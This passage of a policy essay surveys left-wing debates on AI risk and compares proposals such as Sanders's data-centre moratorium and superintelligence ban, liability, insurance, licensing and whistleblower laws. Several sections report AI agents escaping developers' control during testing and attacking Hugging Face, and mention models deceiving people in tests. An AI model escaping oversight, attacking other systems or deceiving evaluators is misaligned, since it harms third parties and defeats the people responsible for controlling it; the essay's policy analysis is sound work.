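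Solove also argues, drawing on Doctorow's book, that talk of an uncontrollable monster hides the people responsible for the harm. This is a good reason to name the company whenever one of its systems misbehaves, but not to deny that a system can get out of control. A zoo is responsible for what its escaped tiger does, even though it no longer controls the tiger.

### Distrust as a reason for alarm

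In *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Jacobin cover story on "capitalism versus humanity", Garrison Lovely complained that the left had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone. When socialists discussed AI, they usually talked about discrimination or lost jobs. Lovely argued that their own theory gave them grounds for alarm. An AI that could do any job would be an ideal worker for capitalists because it would need no wages or breaks and would not join a union. Companies would therefore spend almost anything to build it and be very reluctant to turn it off, which he thought might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange.

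In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he also responds to friends who told him that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence. He says this is "not exactly reassuring", because if society can't restrain the optimizers it already has, it is poorly prepared for stronger ones.

Lovely's reporting also partly supports the critics who say that talk of doom works as marketing for AI. He wrote that Sam Altman had credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the people who warn about extinction, with helping DeepMind get early funding and with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky was trying to achieve the opposite, but people who read his warnings often remembered that superintelligence would be the most important invention ever and forgot that it might kill them. This history gives the left a reason not to leave the subject to the people who raised it.

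Lovely's book *Obsolete* (2026) moves the argument further from philosophy. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and Lovely suggests that we think of it as a machine that produces labour rather than as a new kind of brain. This makes Bender's question about understanding much less important, because an employer can buy labour without caring whether the machine understands anything.

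He also argues that the usual idea of alignment covers only part of the problem. What he calls the "alignment polycrisis" has four layers, which an imaginary health insurer that uses AI to decide claims can illustrate:

- **Technical:** whether the machine does what its owner wants. The insurer's AI might reject claims it was supposed to pay.
- **Normative:** whether the owner wants the right thing. The insurer might want to reject valid claims.
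- **Economic:** whether competition leaves room for care. Lovely expects unregulated companies to do only as much alignment as helps them compete, so an insurer that spends more on checking may lose customers to a cheaper one.
- **Geopolitical:** whether rivalry between states does the same. A government might excuse the AI's developer from safety tests for fear of falling behind China.

The economic and geopolitical layers are multipolar traps, and Lovely's list shows how they can undo success in the other two. He concludes that solving the alignment problem is neither sufficient nor necessary. A perfectly obedient machine could still put everyone out of work, and alignment is unnecessary only as long as nobody builds a machine that needs it.

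Lovely calls people who share his position "AI reformers". They think present harms and possible catastrophes have the same causes: competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. One of Lovely's examples is the chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. The position makes it much easier for people with different fears to work together, but it is slightly overstated. Langosco's CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal even though no competitors or shareholders were involved, so better accountability wouldn't remove every technical fault.

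There is more disagreement about what reformers should ask for. Lovely first looked for proposals that wouldn't make him seem naive, then decided that only stopping would avoid the worst outcomes. In September 2026 he wrote a Guardian article whose headline, as listed on the *Obsolete* website, said it was time to shut AI down. He takes hope from the Nuclear Freeze, the mass movement of the early 1980s that he credits with changing President Reagan's mind about arms control. The precedent suggests that public pressure can work, but the movement never won the freeze itself, and it needed to persuade only two governments, which owned nearly all the nuclear weapons.

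Jacobin's reviewer thinks Lovely refutes most of the arguments he addresses, and enjoys the strange alliances he describes. Elon Musk and the Service Employees International Union have been on the same side about AI, against the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi and the right-wing investor Marc Andreessen. The reviewer also notes that critics who call AI hype share Andreessen's view that hypothetical catastrophes shouldn't determine policy today. This agreement should worry anyone who thinks talk of extinction mainly serves the industry, though it doesn't make the critics wrong.

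### What socialists would want from AI

Evgeny Morozov doubts that putting companies like OpenAI under socialist ownership would be enough. In *Socialism After AI*, an essay published by The Ideas Letter in late 2025, he complains that socialists respond to any new technology with familiar proposals to regulate the platforms, tax the profits, nationalize the leading firms and use the machines for planning. All of these proposals treat the technology as a neutral tool in the wrong hands.

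Morozov thinks capitalism shapes the tools themselves. He cites the historian David Noble, who found that when factories could be automated in several ways, owners chose methods that moved knowledge from workers to managers, even when those methods were somewhat less efficient. Similarly, companies didn't have to present language models as someone to chat with. They could have built something that felt more like a library, but a conversational partner encourages people to become attached to it. A government ministry that took over ChatGPT would inherit that design and might never notice that it was a choice.

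Morozov's main target is Aaron Benanav, a historian at Cornell who has designed a socialist economy in unusual detail. In Benanav's scheme, firms can't use their profits to finance expansion. Instead, they apply for funding from democratic investment boards, which weigh goals such as sustainability, free time and the quality of work. Morozov objects that people can't settle what they value first and then apply it to AI, because using AI changes what they value. Nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of everyday life, and millions of users are working out what it means for teaching or friendship as they go. He would like many public experiments. A city might run an open model trained on local documents for its schools and clinics, under rules that residents set, and archivists might build models for endangered languages.

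In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in early 2026, Benanav replied that experiments use up resources. Under his scheme, a school could try existing AI tools without asking anyone. But a new system for the whole district might cost 20 to 30 million points, the scheme's currency for firms. If the education sector had 100 million points to invest that year, funding the system would leave less for other projects, and somebody would have to choose between them. He adds that his boards wouldn't need a fixed list of values, because people would discover and revise their priorities by arguing over actual projects.

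Benanav has the better of this exchange, because Morozov's essay doesn't explain who would decide which experiments get the money. Morozov's answer, quoted in The Ideas Letter, is that he was asking about "strategy and desire, not institutional plumbing". He says socialism has to compete with capitalism's promise to make people more creative and more capable. That is a fair reason to want more than good institutions, but it doesn't explain who would pay for a city's computers.

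Neither Benanav nor Morozov pays much attention to losing control of AI. About six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Benanav wrote that companies kept announcing AI agents and never delivered them. Morozov's advice to try, fail and try again works well for a housing office's chatbot, but it works only if people survive the failure and can withdraw the model. His complaint about treating tools as neutral is more useful here than his remedy. A state that nationalized an AI company to make it safe would also acquire agents that the company had built to replace people, and the methods used to train them.

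### Whether the left is winning

Kagan-Kans argues that the intellectual left has taken itself out of the debate by treating AI as fake, which leaves it nothing to do except wait for the bubble to burst. He quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 all describing AI as a device that rearranges or predicts words. He compares them to some conservatives who used to dismiss climate change because carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, a correct figure that doesn't indicate how much heat the gas traps. He partly blames universities. The researchers most optimistic about AI tended to leave for companies, which had the computers, so people who trust professors more than companies hear mostly from sceptics.

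Merchant replied within about a week in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. Polls showed Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about AI, and coalitions were blocking data centres across the country. Laws to restrain AI had majority support in states such as New York and California, and the public had cheered the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023. Merchant gave left-liberal critics much of the credit, though he conceded that AI executives helped by telling everyone they planned to automate the world's jobs.

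Kagan-Kans and Merchant mostly address different questions. Kagan-Kans shows that several magazines misjudged the technology, though he chose the quotations himself and doesn't count how many articles took another view. One of his few statistics is that 44% of Republican political consultants use AI daily for work, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. This may matter in elections, but a consultant can use AI to write fundraising emails without thinking about its dangers. Merchant shows that the public wants restraint, and later votes supported him. Giella reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November 2026 midterms.

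It is harder to show that the left persuaded them. Giella also cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, far more than support the left. Most Americans in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, an answer few people would give if they believed AI was a word-guessing trick. The public seems to have come to support the policies that left-wing critics wanted, but not for the reason many of those critics gave.

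Catherine Bracy is better placed to judge than Merchant or Kagan-Kans, because her group, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organizations in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she praises Merchant's evidence but mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. She thinks the public turned against AI largely because the industry behaved so badly, and that the left hasn't given people a story to explain their anger. Campaigners talk about "algorithmic bias" while parents worry about children confiding in chatbots. The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* makes a more philosophical criticism, asking why people who deny any fixed human nature should prefer human agency to machine efficiency. They could reasonably answer that people would mind losing their agency.

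Bracy also says that whether AI is overhyped "doesn't really matter" politically, because it is already changing society. She is right about laws governing work. A contract that stops a studio from replacing its writers with AI protects them however well the AI writes. But the question matters a lot for extinction risk, because banning superintelligence is pointless unless somebody might be able to build it.

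Her experience offers mixed evidence for the displacement claim. She complains that AI safety groups have more money than hers and save their harshest criticism for the left, which suggests some rivalry. But the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter and known for warning about extinction, also gave her a new audience. At a conference it organized in New Orleans, she discussed corporate power with religious leaders, right-wing influencers and bereaved parents, nearly all of whom she had never met, and helped write a joint declaration.

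### Unions and the left outside the United States

Unions have concentrated on jobs. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* describes a press conference where the heads of America's main union federation, its car workers' union and its two big teachers' unions joined the senator to warn about AI replacing people. Britain's Trades Union Congress published a draft law in 2024 that would let workers demand a human review of important decisions AI makes about them, such as dismissals. Neither position depends on a view about superintelligence. The service employees' union came closer to that subject when it joined Musk in supporting California's SB 1047, a bill about AI catastrophes. If gradual disempowerment is a real danger, other unions have a strong reason to follow, because strikes would become less effective.

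Left parties elsewhere have not produced a figure as prominent on extinction as Sanders. Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it presented AI mainly as a source of growth. The discussion has spread further among intellectuals. Nueva Sociedad, a Latin American journal, published Morozov's essay in Spanish as *El socialismo después de la IA* in August 2026. The British journalist Aaron Bastani imagined in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) that machines could free people from most work, and Kagan-Kans presents him as an example to the rest of the left. According to a reply on the website Aftermath, however, Bastani doesn't appear to support generative AI.

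Some people on the left outside the United States are also suspicious of the subject. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, has spent decades trying to discuss advanced AI in left-leaning circles. He told Kagan-Kans that people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech. He understands why, since executives say their technology might destroy the world and then build it, and newcomers conclude that the executives are either psychopaths or lying.

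### Sanders on oligarchs and extinction

Bernie Sanders, the most famous socialist in American politics, has warned both that AI could take people's jobs and that it could escape human control. In October 2025 his office published a report saying that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. Soon afterwards, in a Guardian article called *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he wrote of "a very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. When he called for a halt to new data centres late that year, he spoke mostly about money and work. The Independent quotes him asking whether Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Thiel were staying up at night worrying about working people.

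During 2026 Bernie Sanders put more emphasis on control. He told his constituents that the billionaires who own AI companies must not be allowed to "play God" (Waterbury Roundabout, *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters' views on AI, robotics technology*). In August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, accusing them of betraying their own safety commitments. According to Common Dreams, he urged them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control."

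On December 2, Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that this had no legal force because only the president can declare one. Gioino adds that Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not advanced since September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. In his speech, he discussed jobs, privacy, democracy and children's well-being before the possibility that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence.

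Sanders links the oligarchs to extinction through their political spending. He says that every state would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick, and that a toymaker whose product killed children would face an investigation, but that Congress lets companies build something that experts say could wipe out humanity. He attributes this to the hundreds of millions of dollars the industry spends on campaigns and lobbying. This argument is more modest than the root-cause claim, because restaurants and toymakers are capitalist businesses too, and Sanders is asking for AI companies to face similar rules.

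Sanders also cites the oligarchs' own warnings about AI. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reports that the speech would cite warnings from Musk, who is on Sanders's list of AI oligarchs, Amodei and Meta's Alexandr Wang, as well as from Hinton and Bengio. This is consistent, since one can quote a tobacco executive who admits that cigarettes kill without trusting him to write the health warnings.

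Sanders is a clear counterexample to the strongest version of the displacement claim, that worrying about extinction makes people stop criticizing capital. He has become more worried about extinction, and he attacks billionaires as much as ever. But he had attacked them for decades before he turned to AI, so displacement was especially unlikely in his case. A young politician with no such record might find it easier to warn about runaway AI than to offend donors. Sanders is also not typical of the left. Kagan-Kans calls him a lonely voice, though Curi reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals.

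Sanders's speeches can't show what he would otherwise have talked about, either. A better test of whether superintelligence crowds out other causes begins in January, when he is due to return as chairman of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. The committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, so researchers could count how many he gives to AI and check whether he holds fewer on drug prices and union rights than when he last chaired it.

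## Laws and policies aimed at both corporate power and catastrophe

Sanders has proposed two bills to address his two worries, and other politicians have proposed licences, lawsuits, taxes and public ownership. A law that weakens companies doesn't necessarily make AI safer, and an effective safety law can leave a few companies richer than before. It therefore makes sense to ask how each proposal limits corporate power, how it lowers the chance of catastrophe, and where those two aims conflict. The answers depend mostly on what a company would do differently under the law.

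### A halt to data centres

Sanders introduced the first bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in the U.S. Senate in March and announced it with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing representative from New York. It would stop anyone from building or upgrading AI data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run models. It covers any site that companies use for AI "at scale". It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, about as much as 16,000 American homes use, if they have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI hardware needs.

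The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions and one of those laws expressly ended it. The federal government would have to approve AI products before their release and make sure they did not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Congress would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills or take subsidies, and the communities affected could refuse the centres.

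The conditions for ending the halt cover both extinction and electricity bills, so companies that wanted to build again would have to accept redistribution as well as safety reviews. That will please people who care about both, but it makes the halt hard to end. No government has found a way to stop a useful technology from displacing workers. If Congress agreed about safety but disagreed about wealth, it would have to either leave the halt in place or repeal it and lose all the conditions, including those on safety.

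Existing data centres would keep running, so a company could still train its next model on the computers it had. The bill would slow the growth of computing capacity and probably of AI's abilities. But if demand for computing kept rising while the supply stayed the same, companies that already owned data centres could charge more. The largest owners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their hardware would age because the bill also forbids upgrades, but for some years the bill could make some of the Big Tech companies it targets richer.

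### A ban on superintelligence

The second bill restricts what AI systems can do rather than where companies run them. Sanders introduced it on September 23 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, which their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

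The first definition is much wider than the usual one. Leading models already match people at many tasks, so officials would soon have to decide whether the ban covered products that millions of people use. The second is closer to what people fear but harder to test, because evaluators can let a model break into a simulated company but can't let it try to overthrow a real government.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI probably passed that level with GPT-4 in 2023. The pause would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who wanted to end the pause would therefore have to set up the regulator first, but could staff it with friends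 of the industry, who might write weak rules.

After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it. Casar also highlighted a ban on "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive people, help design biological weapons, or modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch for. The difference between a ban and a warning sign matters because many present models can deceive people in tests, so a strict ban on that capacity would leave few models legal.

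Companies that broke the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves them. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars might accept almost any fine. Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, so the threat of prison is more likely to change their decisions, provided inspectors would catch them.

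Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that the companies have made similar promises. OpenAI said that it would "halt further development" if its technology outran its ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic and Meta said much the same. But none of them could be sure that the others would stop too. A law could give them that assurance, at least about their American rivals, as the fine does in the two-laboratory game. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the ban because he thinks the present course will most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

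The bill would do little about ordinary corporate power, so it would not address most of what critics of capitalism object to. Companies would keep their profits, customers and existing products. They would lose the right to decide whether to build superintelligence, though, and that decision may matter more than all their others.

### What Congress might pass

Neither bill had much chance in the Republican Congress, and both will expire when it ends in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) wrote on the morning after the November elections that Democrats might hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of 435 House seats in the next Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. That is conceivable, since Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and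 Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, both oppose data centres.

The president is a bigger obstacle. Trump can still veto federal laws, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. On Hashim's figures, the Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. In September, according to Roll Call, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

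Hashim expects a less drastic bill to pass in the first months of 2027, with tough safety standards and compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, partly because AI companies are becoming less hostile to regulation. He mentions data-centre moratoria as a possibility, but not a ban on superintelligence. This is one journalist's forecast, made the day after a landslide. If he is right, government approval before release, which appears in both of Sanders's bills, is the part of Sanders's programme most likely to become law.

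States and towns are restricting data centres without waiting for Congress. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. But a town that refuses a data centre can't make its owner test models or share profits, and the owner may build in another state.

### California against OpenAI

Congress never passed a serious law on social media, so judges and juries ended up regulating it, as the technology journalist Casey Newton recalls in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Courts may be starting to regulate AI in the same way. On November 16, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents.

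The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on existing law, namely the state's ban on unfair and misleading business practices and the old doctrine of public nuisance, which covers conduct such as fouling a town's air. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from its models while testing them, assured the public that it kept these tests under strict control, and missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, only when Hugging Face told it. It has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

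Bonta makes both of the arguments that the slogan presents as opposed. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames a culture that put growth "over safety and accountability", much as Chiang might. But he also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. The two arguments are consistent because he accuses OpenAI of being careless with models that, he says, it knew were dangerous. Florida's Republican attorney general had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over ChatGPT's effects on users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* quotes his claim that the company was on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes".

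OpenAI's spokesman replied that California was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). That may be true, but it doesn't excuse any harm OpenAI causes. It is a better argument for rules that bind the whole industry.

The penalty OpenAI could face depends on how the court counts violations. California's unfair-competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, too little to matter much to the company. If the court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. An injunction could matter more than either penalty, because a judge could order the company to isolate and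 monitor its agents before it runs another test. The case could also reveal internal documents. Bonta complains that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas mainly with blog posts and other public material.

### Damages and insurance

Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Economists would call that cost an externality, and liability makes the company bear it. In most negligence cases, the victim must show that the company was careless, which is hard without an agreed standard for careful AI development. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took care. European rules due to apply from December 9, 2026 extend strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would let people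 sue over AI systems as they can over faulty cars.

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of damages doesn't deter it from risking larger losses. Compulsory insurance partly solves this. Suppose an insurer thinks a laboratory's tests have a 2% chance each year of causing $5 billion in damage. The insurer must charge at least $100 million a year to cover the average loss. If isolating its agents better cuts the chance to 0.5%, the average loss falls to $25 million. The laboratory could then save $75 million a year in premiums, which gives it a reason to improve isolation long before any disaster.

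Insurers have to be able to estimate the risk, however, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Nuclear power offers a precedent. The United States has required reactor owners to carry insurance since 1957, and they must now also contribute to a common fund after a serious accident at any reactor. In return, the law caps their total liability at about $16 billion. A similar cap for AI would protect companies from paying the full cost of the largest disasters, which are the ones people most want them to prevent.

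Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, so the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts add extra damages in smaller cases that could have turned out much worse. Suppose an attack costs $10 million, but one in a thousand attacks of that kind causes $100 billion in uncollectable damage. The average uncollectable loss is $100 million per attack, so the court would order the company to pay $110 million. This would make near misses expensive for companies while victims can still sue. But a judge or jury would have to guess the one-in-a-thousand probability.

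### Licences and tests

Licensing takes effect earlier than a lawsuit, because a company must get permission before it does something that could cause harm. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to a licence in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The Department of Energy would run the tests. According to Congress Docket, these would include mock attacks on each system's safeguards and, where feasible, assessments by independent outsiders.

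The minimum fine is less than 1% of Meta's average daily profit in 2025, so a large company could easily afford it. Rules that apply only to deployment also leave a gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released, so a test before release would have come too late. The Sanders-Casar bill would cover this gap better by requiring companies to submit plans before development and officials to monitor their systems at every stage.

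The usual objection is that licences entrench large firms. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to American AI politics, lists this among the beliefs of the "Tech Right", a faction that includes the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A $20 million review would add 2% to the cost of a billion-dollar project but triple the cost of a $10 million one. A high threshold avoids most of the problem, since a small start-up can't afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations. But as computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will reach that threshold, so officials would have to keep revising it.

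If licences left only three or four companies building the most powerful models, customers and workers would be worse off. But inspectors could watch four companies more easily than forty, and in *Racing to the Precipice* competitors take fewer risks when there are fewer of them. Limiting corporate power conflicts with preventing catastrophe here. A government could reduce the conflict by limiting licence holders' prices or profits as a condition of the licence, as it often does with electricity companies. It could also pay for small developers' tests.

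### Breaking companies up and letting them agree

Antitrust law can limit a dominant company's power, but by strengthening its competitors it may also speed up the AI race. In September 2025, a federal judge who had found that Google illegally monopolized internet search barred it from signing exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app. He also ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. AI companies such as OpenAI could benefit from both orders.

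The danger of breaking up a company depends on how the government divides it. Splitting one AI laboratory into two adds a competitor to the race to develop AI, while making a cloud-computing company sell its shares in a laboratory reduces the owner's power without adding a competitor. People who fear both monopoly and catastrophe should therefore prefer to separate AI laboratories from the businesses that supply them.

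Congress could make an exception where antitrust law stops AI laboratories from agreeing to slow down together. During the Covid pandemic, the American government used the Defense Production Act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment under official supervision, with some protection from antitrust suits. A similar arrangement for AI could cover tests, security and release dates, but not prices or wages. Officials would need to attend the meetings, because technology companies have misused private agreements before. Apple, Google and several others agreed not to recruit one another's engineers, which helped hold down pay, until the Justice Department stopped them in 2010.

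### Public money, public models and company boards

In June 2026, Sanders proposed a public wealth fund. According to Fortune, a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies would pay for it. If the fund owned 10% of companies that together paid shareholders $100 billion a year, it would receive $10 billion, or about $29 for each American. Paying everyone $1,000 a year would take $340 billion. The fund would become important only if AI companies became far more profitable than in this example, which is also when people would most need it.

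A one-time tax does little to change a company's later behavior, because the company owes the same amount whether it is careful or reckless. An annual tax on computing would make every large training run more expensive. The fund could make AI harder to slow down. Norway has kept drilling for the oil that pays for its fund, and a government that relied on AI dividends would lose income whenever it delayed a model. Congress would therefore have to keep the fund separate from the regulator.

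Public models, such as Switzerland's Apertus, reduce companies' power by giving schools and hospitals another supplier. California's SB 53 also created a group to plan a public computing cluster. Public models and computing don't make private laboratories more careful, and a public laboratory that tried to match the best private models would add another competitor to the race.

Other reformers would change whom directors serve. OpenAI's commercial arm is already a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public's. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting that balance, so Hugging Face couldn't have sued on those grounds. Bonta sought a stronger safeguard when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates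 OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company signed a binding agreement that required security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. The attack on Hugging Face came within a year. A committee might have more effect if workers or the public chose some of its members and it could stop a training run, though it would still be reluctant to do so while competitors carried on.

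### Protecting people who speak up

AI companies have sometimes made it harder for insiders to alert the public. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but building a dangerous model may be legal. SB 53 therefore protects employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a substantial danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. This protection covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing serious safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who noticed a danger might not qualify. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would cover more people and entitle whistleblowers to get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay if their company punished them.

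Laws that protect whistleblowers change managers' decisions by making secrets harder to keep. They help against both consumer fraud and catastrophe, and cost very little. The main risk is that a whistleblower could reveal methods that help a rival or a thief. The law should therefore protect a report to a regulator more strongly than a post on social media.

### What a pause would leave alone

Critics on the left may object that a pause would not change who holds economic power. If Congress stopped all advanced AI development, employers could still use existing models to cut jobs, and Amazon would still own its warehouses. The leading AI companies would also be protected from new competitors.

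This is a good reason to combine a pause with taxes and labour laws. But a pause would also give workers more time to win those laws before employers come to need their labour less, as Kulveit and colleagues expect they will.

### Whether AI would move abroad

Newton warns that AI companies can move their data centres to other states, to other countries, "or even into space". The moratorium bill would address this by requiring the government to block exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those on Sanders's list. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that this would stop a global race.

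The ban would make it hard to rebuild an American data centre in Canada. No country has laws that meet the whole list, so at first the ban would apply almost everywhere. American chipmakers would lose most of their foreign AI business, and many of their customers would turn to China's chipmakers, who would have more money to improve their products. The ban could slow the race for a few years and leave the United States with less influence over it afterwards.

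The Sanders-Casar bill relies more on diplomacy. The new department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to set rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against voluntary promises, but it doesn't address the worry about China.

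A better reply is that the United States can pause for about as long as its lead lasts without falling behind, and can use that time to negotiate. Pausing first might show that it is serious, or it might give up something it could have traded. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has asked for an agreement on inspections and safety standards, which each side could accept without trusting the other much.

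### A regulator with too much power

Anyone who distrusts concentrated power also has reason to worry about a department that can approve, forbid or destroy AI systems. Its head would sit in the president's cabinet, and a president could ask for favours. A company that criticized the government might wait longer for its licence. The words "undermining the U.S. government" are especially risky, because an official could apply them to a system that helps journalists or protesters. The official summary describes a ban on any "person or entity" building superintelligence but doesn't mention the armed forces. If the government exempted itself, it alone could lawfully build superintelligence in the country.

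Defenders of the bill can reply that a handful of executives already use this power without a licence, an election or a duty to give reasons. That justifies a regulator, but not this design. Congress could give the job to a commission whose members come from both parties and serve fixed terms, as it did with nuclear power. It could also let companies appeal the commission's decisions in court, require the commission to publish its reasons, and apply the same ban to the armed forces. The bill's advisory board of experts would provide independent advice, but the president could ignore it.

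The table compares the proposals.

| Instrument | How it limits corporate power | How it lowers the chance of catastrophe | Where the aims conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Companies can't expand until Congress shares their wealth and communities get a veto | Slows the growth of computing | Existing data centres become more valuable |
| Superintelligence ban and pause | Companies lose one very large decision but keep their profits | Forbids the most dangerous systems | Protects today's leaders and gives the state great power |
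| Liability | Companies pay for harm, and lawsuits can expose their documents | Rewards precautions, but not against losses too big to pay | Rich companies survive suits that would ruin small ones |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers can demand safeguards | Makes risky tests cost more each year | A legal limit on damages would shield companies |
| Licences and tests | Companies need permission to proceed | Can stop a dangerous model before it does harm, if the rules cover development | May leave fewer, larger companies |
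| Antitrust | Divides companies or opens their markets | Little directly, unless it allows supervised safety agreements | Can add racers and forbid joint delays |
| Public wealth fund | Gives the public part of the profits | Little, if the tax is paid only once | The government gains a reason to want faster growth |
| Public models | Give users another supplier | Little, unless the public laboratory develops safer methods that others adopt | Can add a racer |
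| Duties to stakeholders | Directors must consider more than shareholders | Help if someone can stop a training run | A careful company may fall behind reckless ones |
| Whistleblower protection | Makes misconduct harder to hide | Gives regulators earlier warning | Very little, apart from the risk of leaking dangerous methods |
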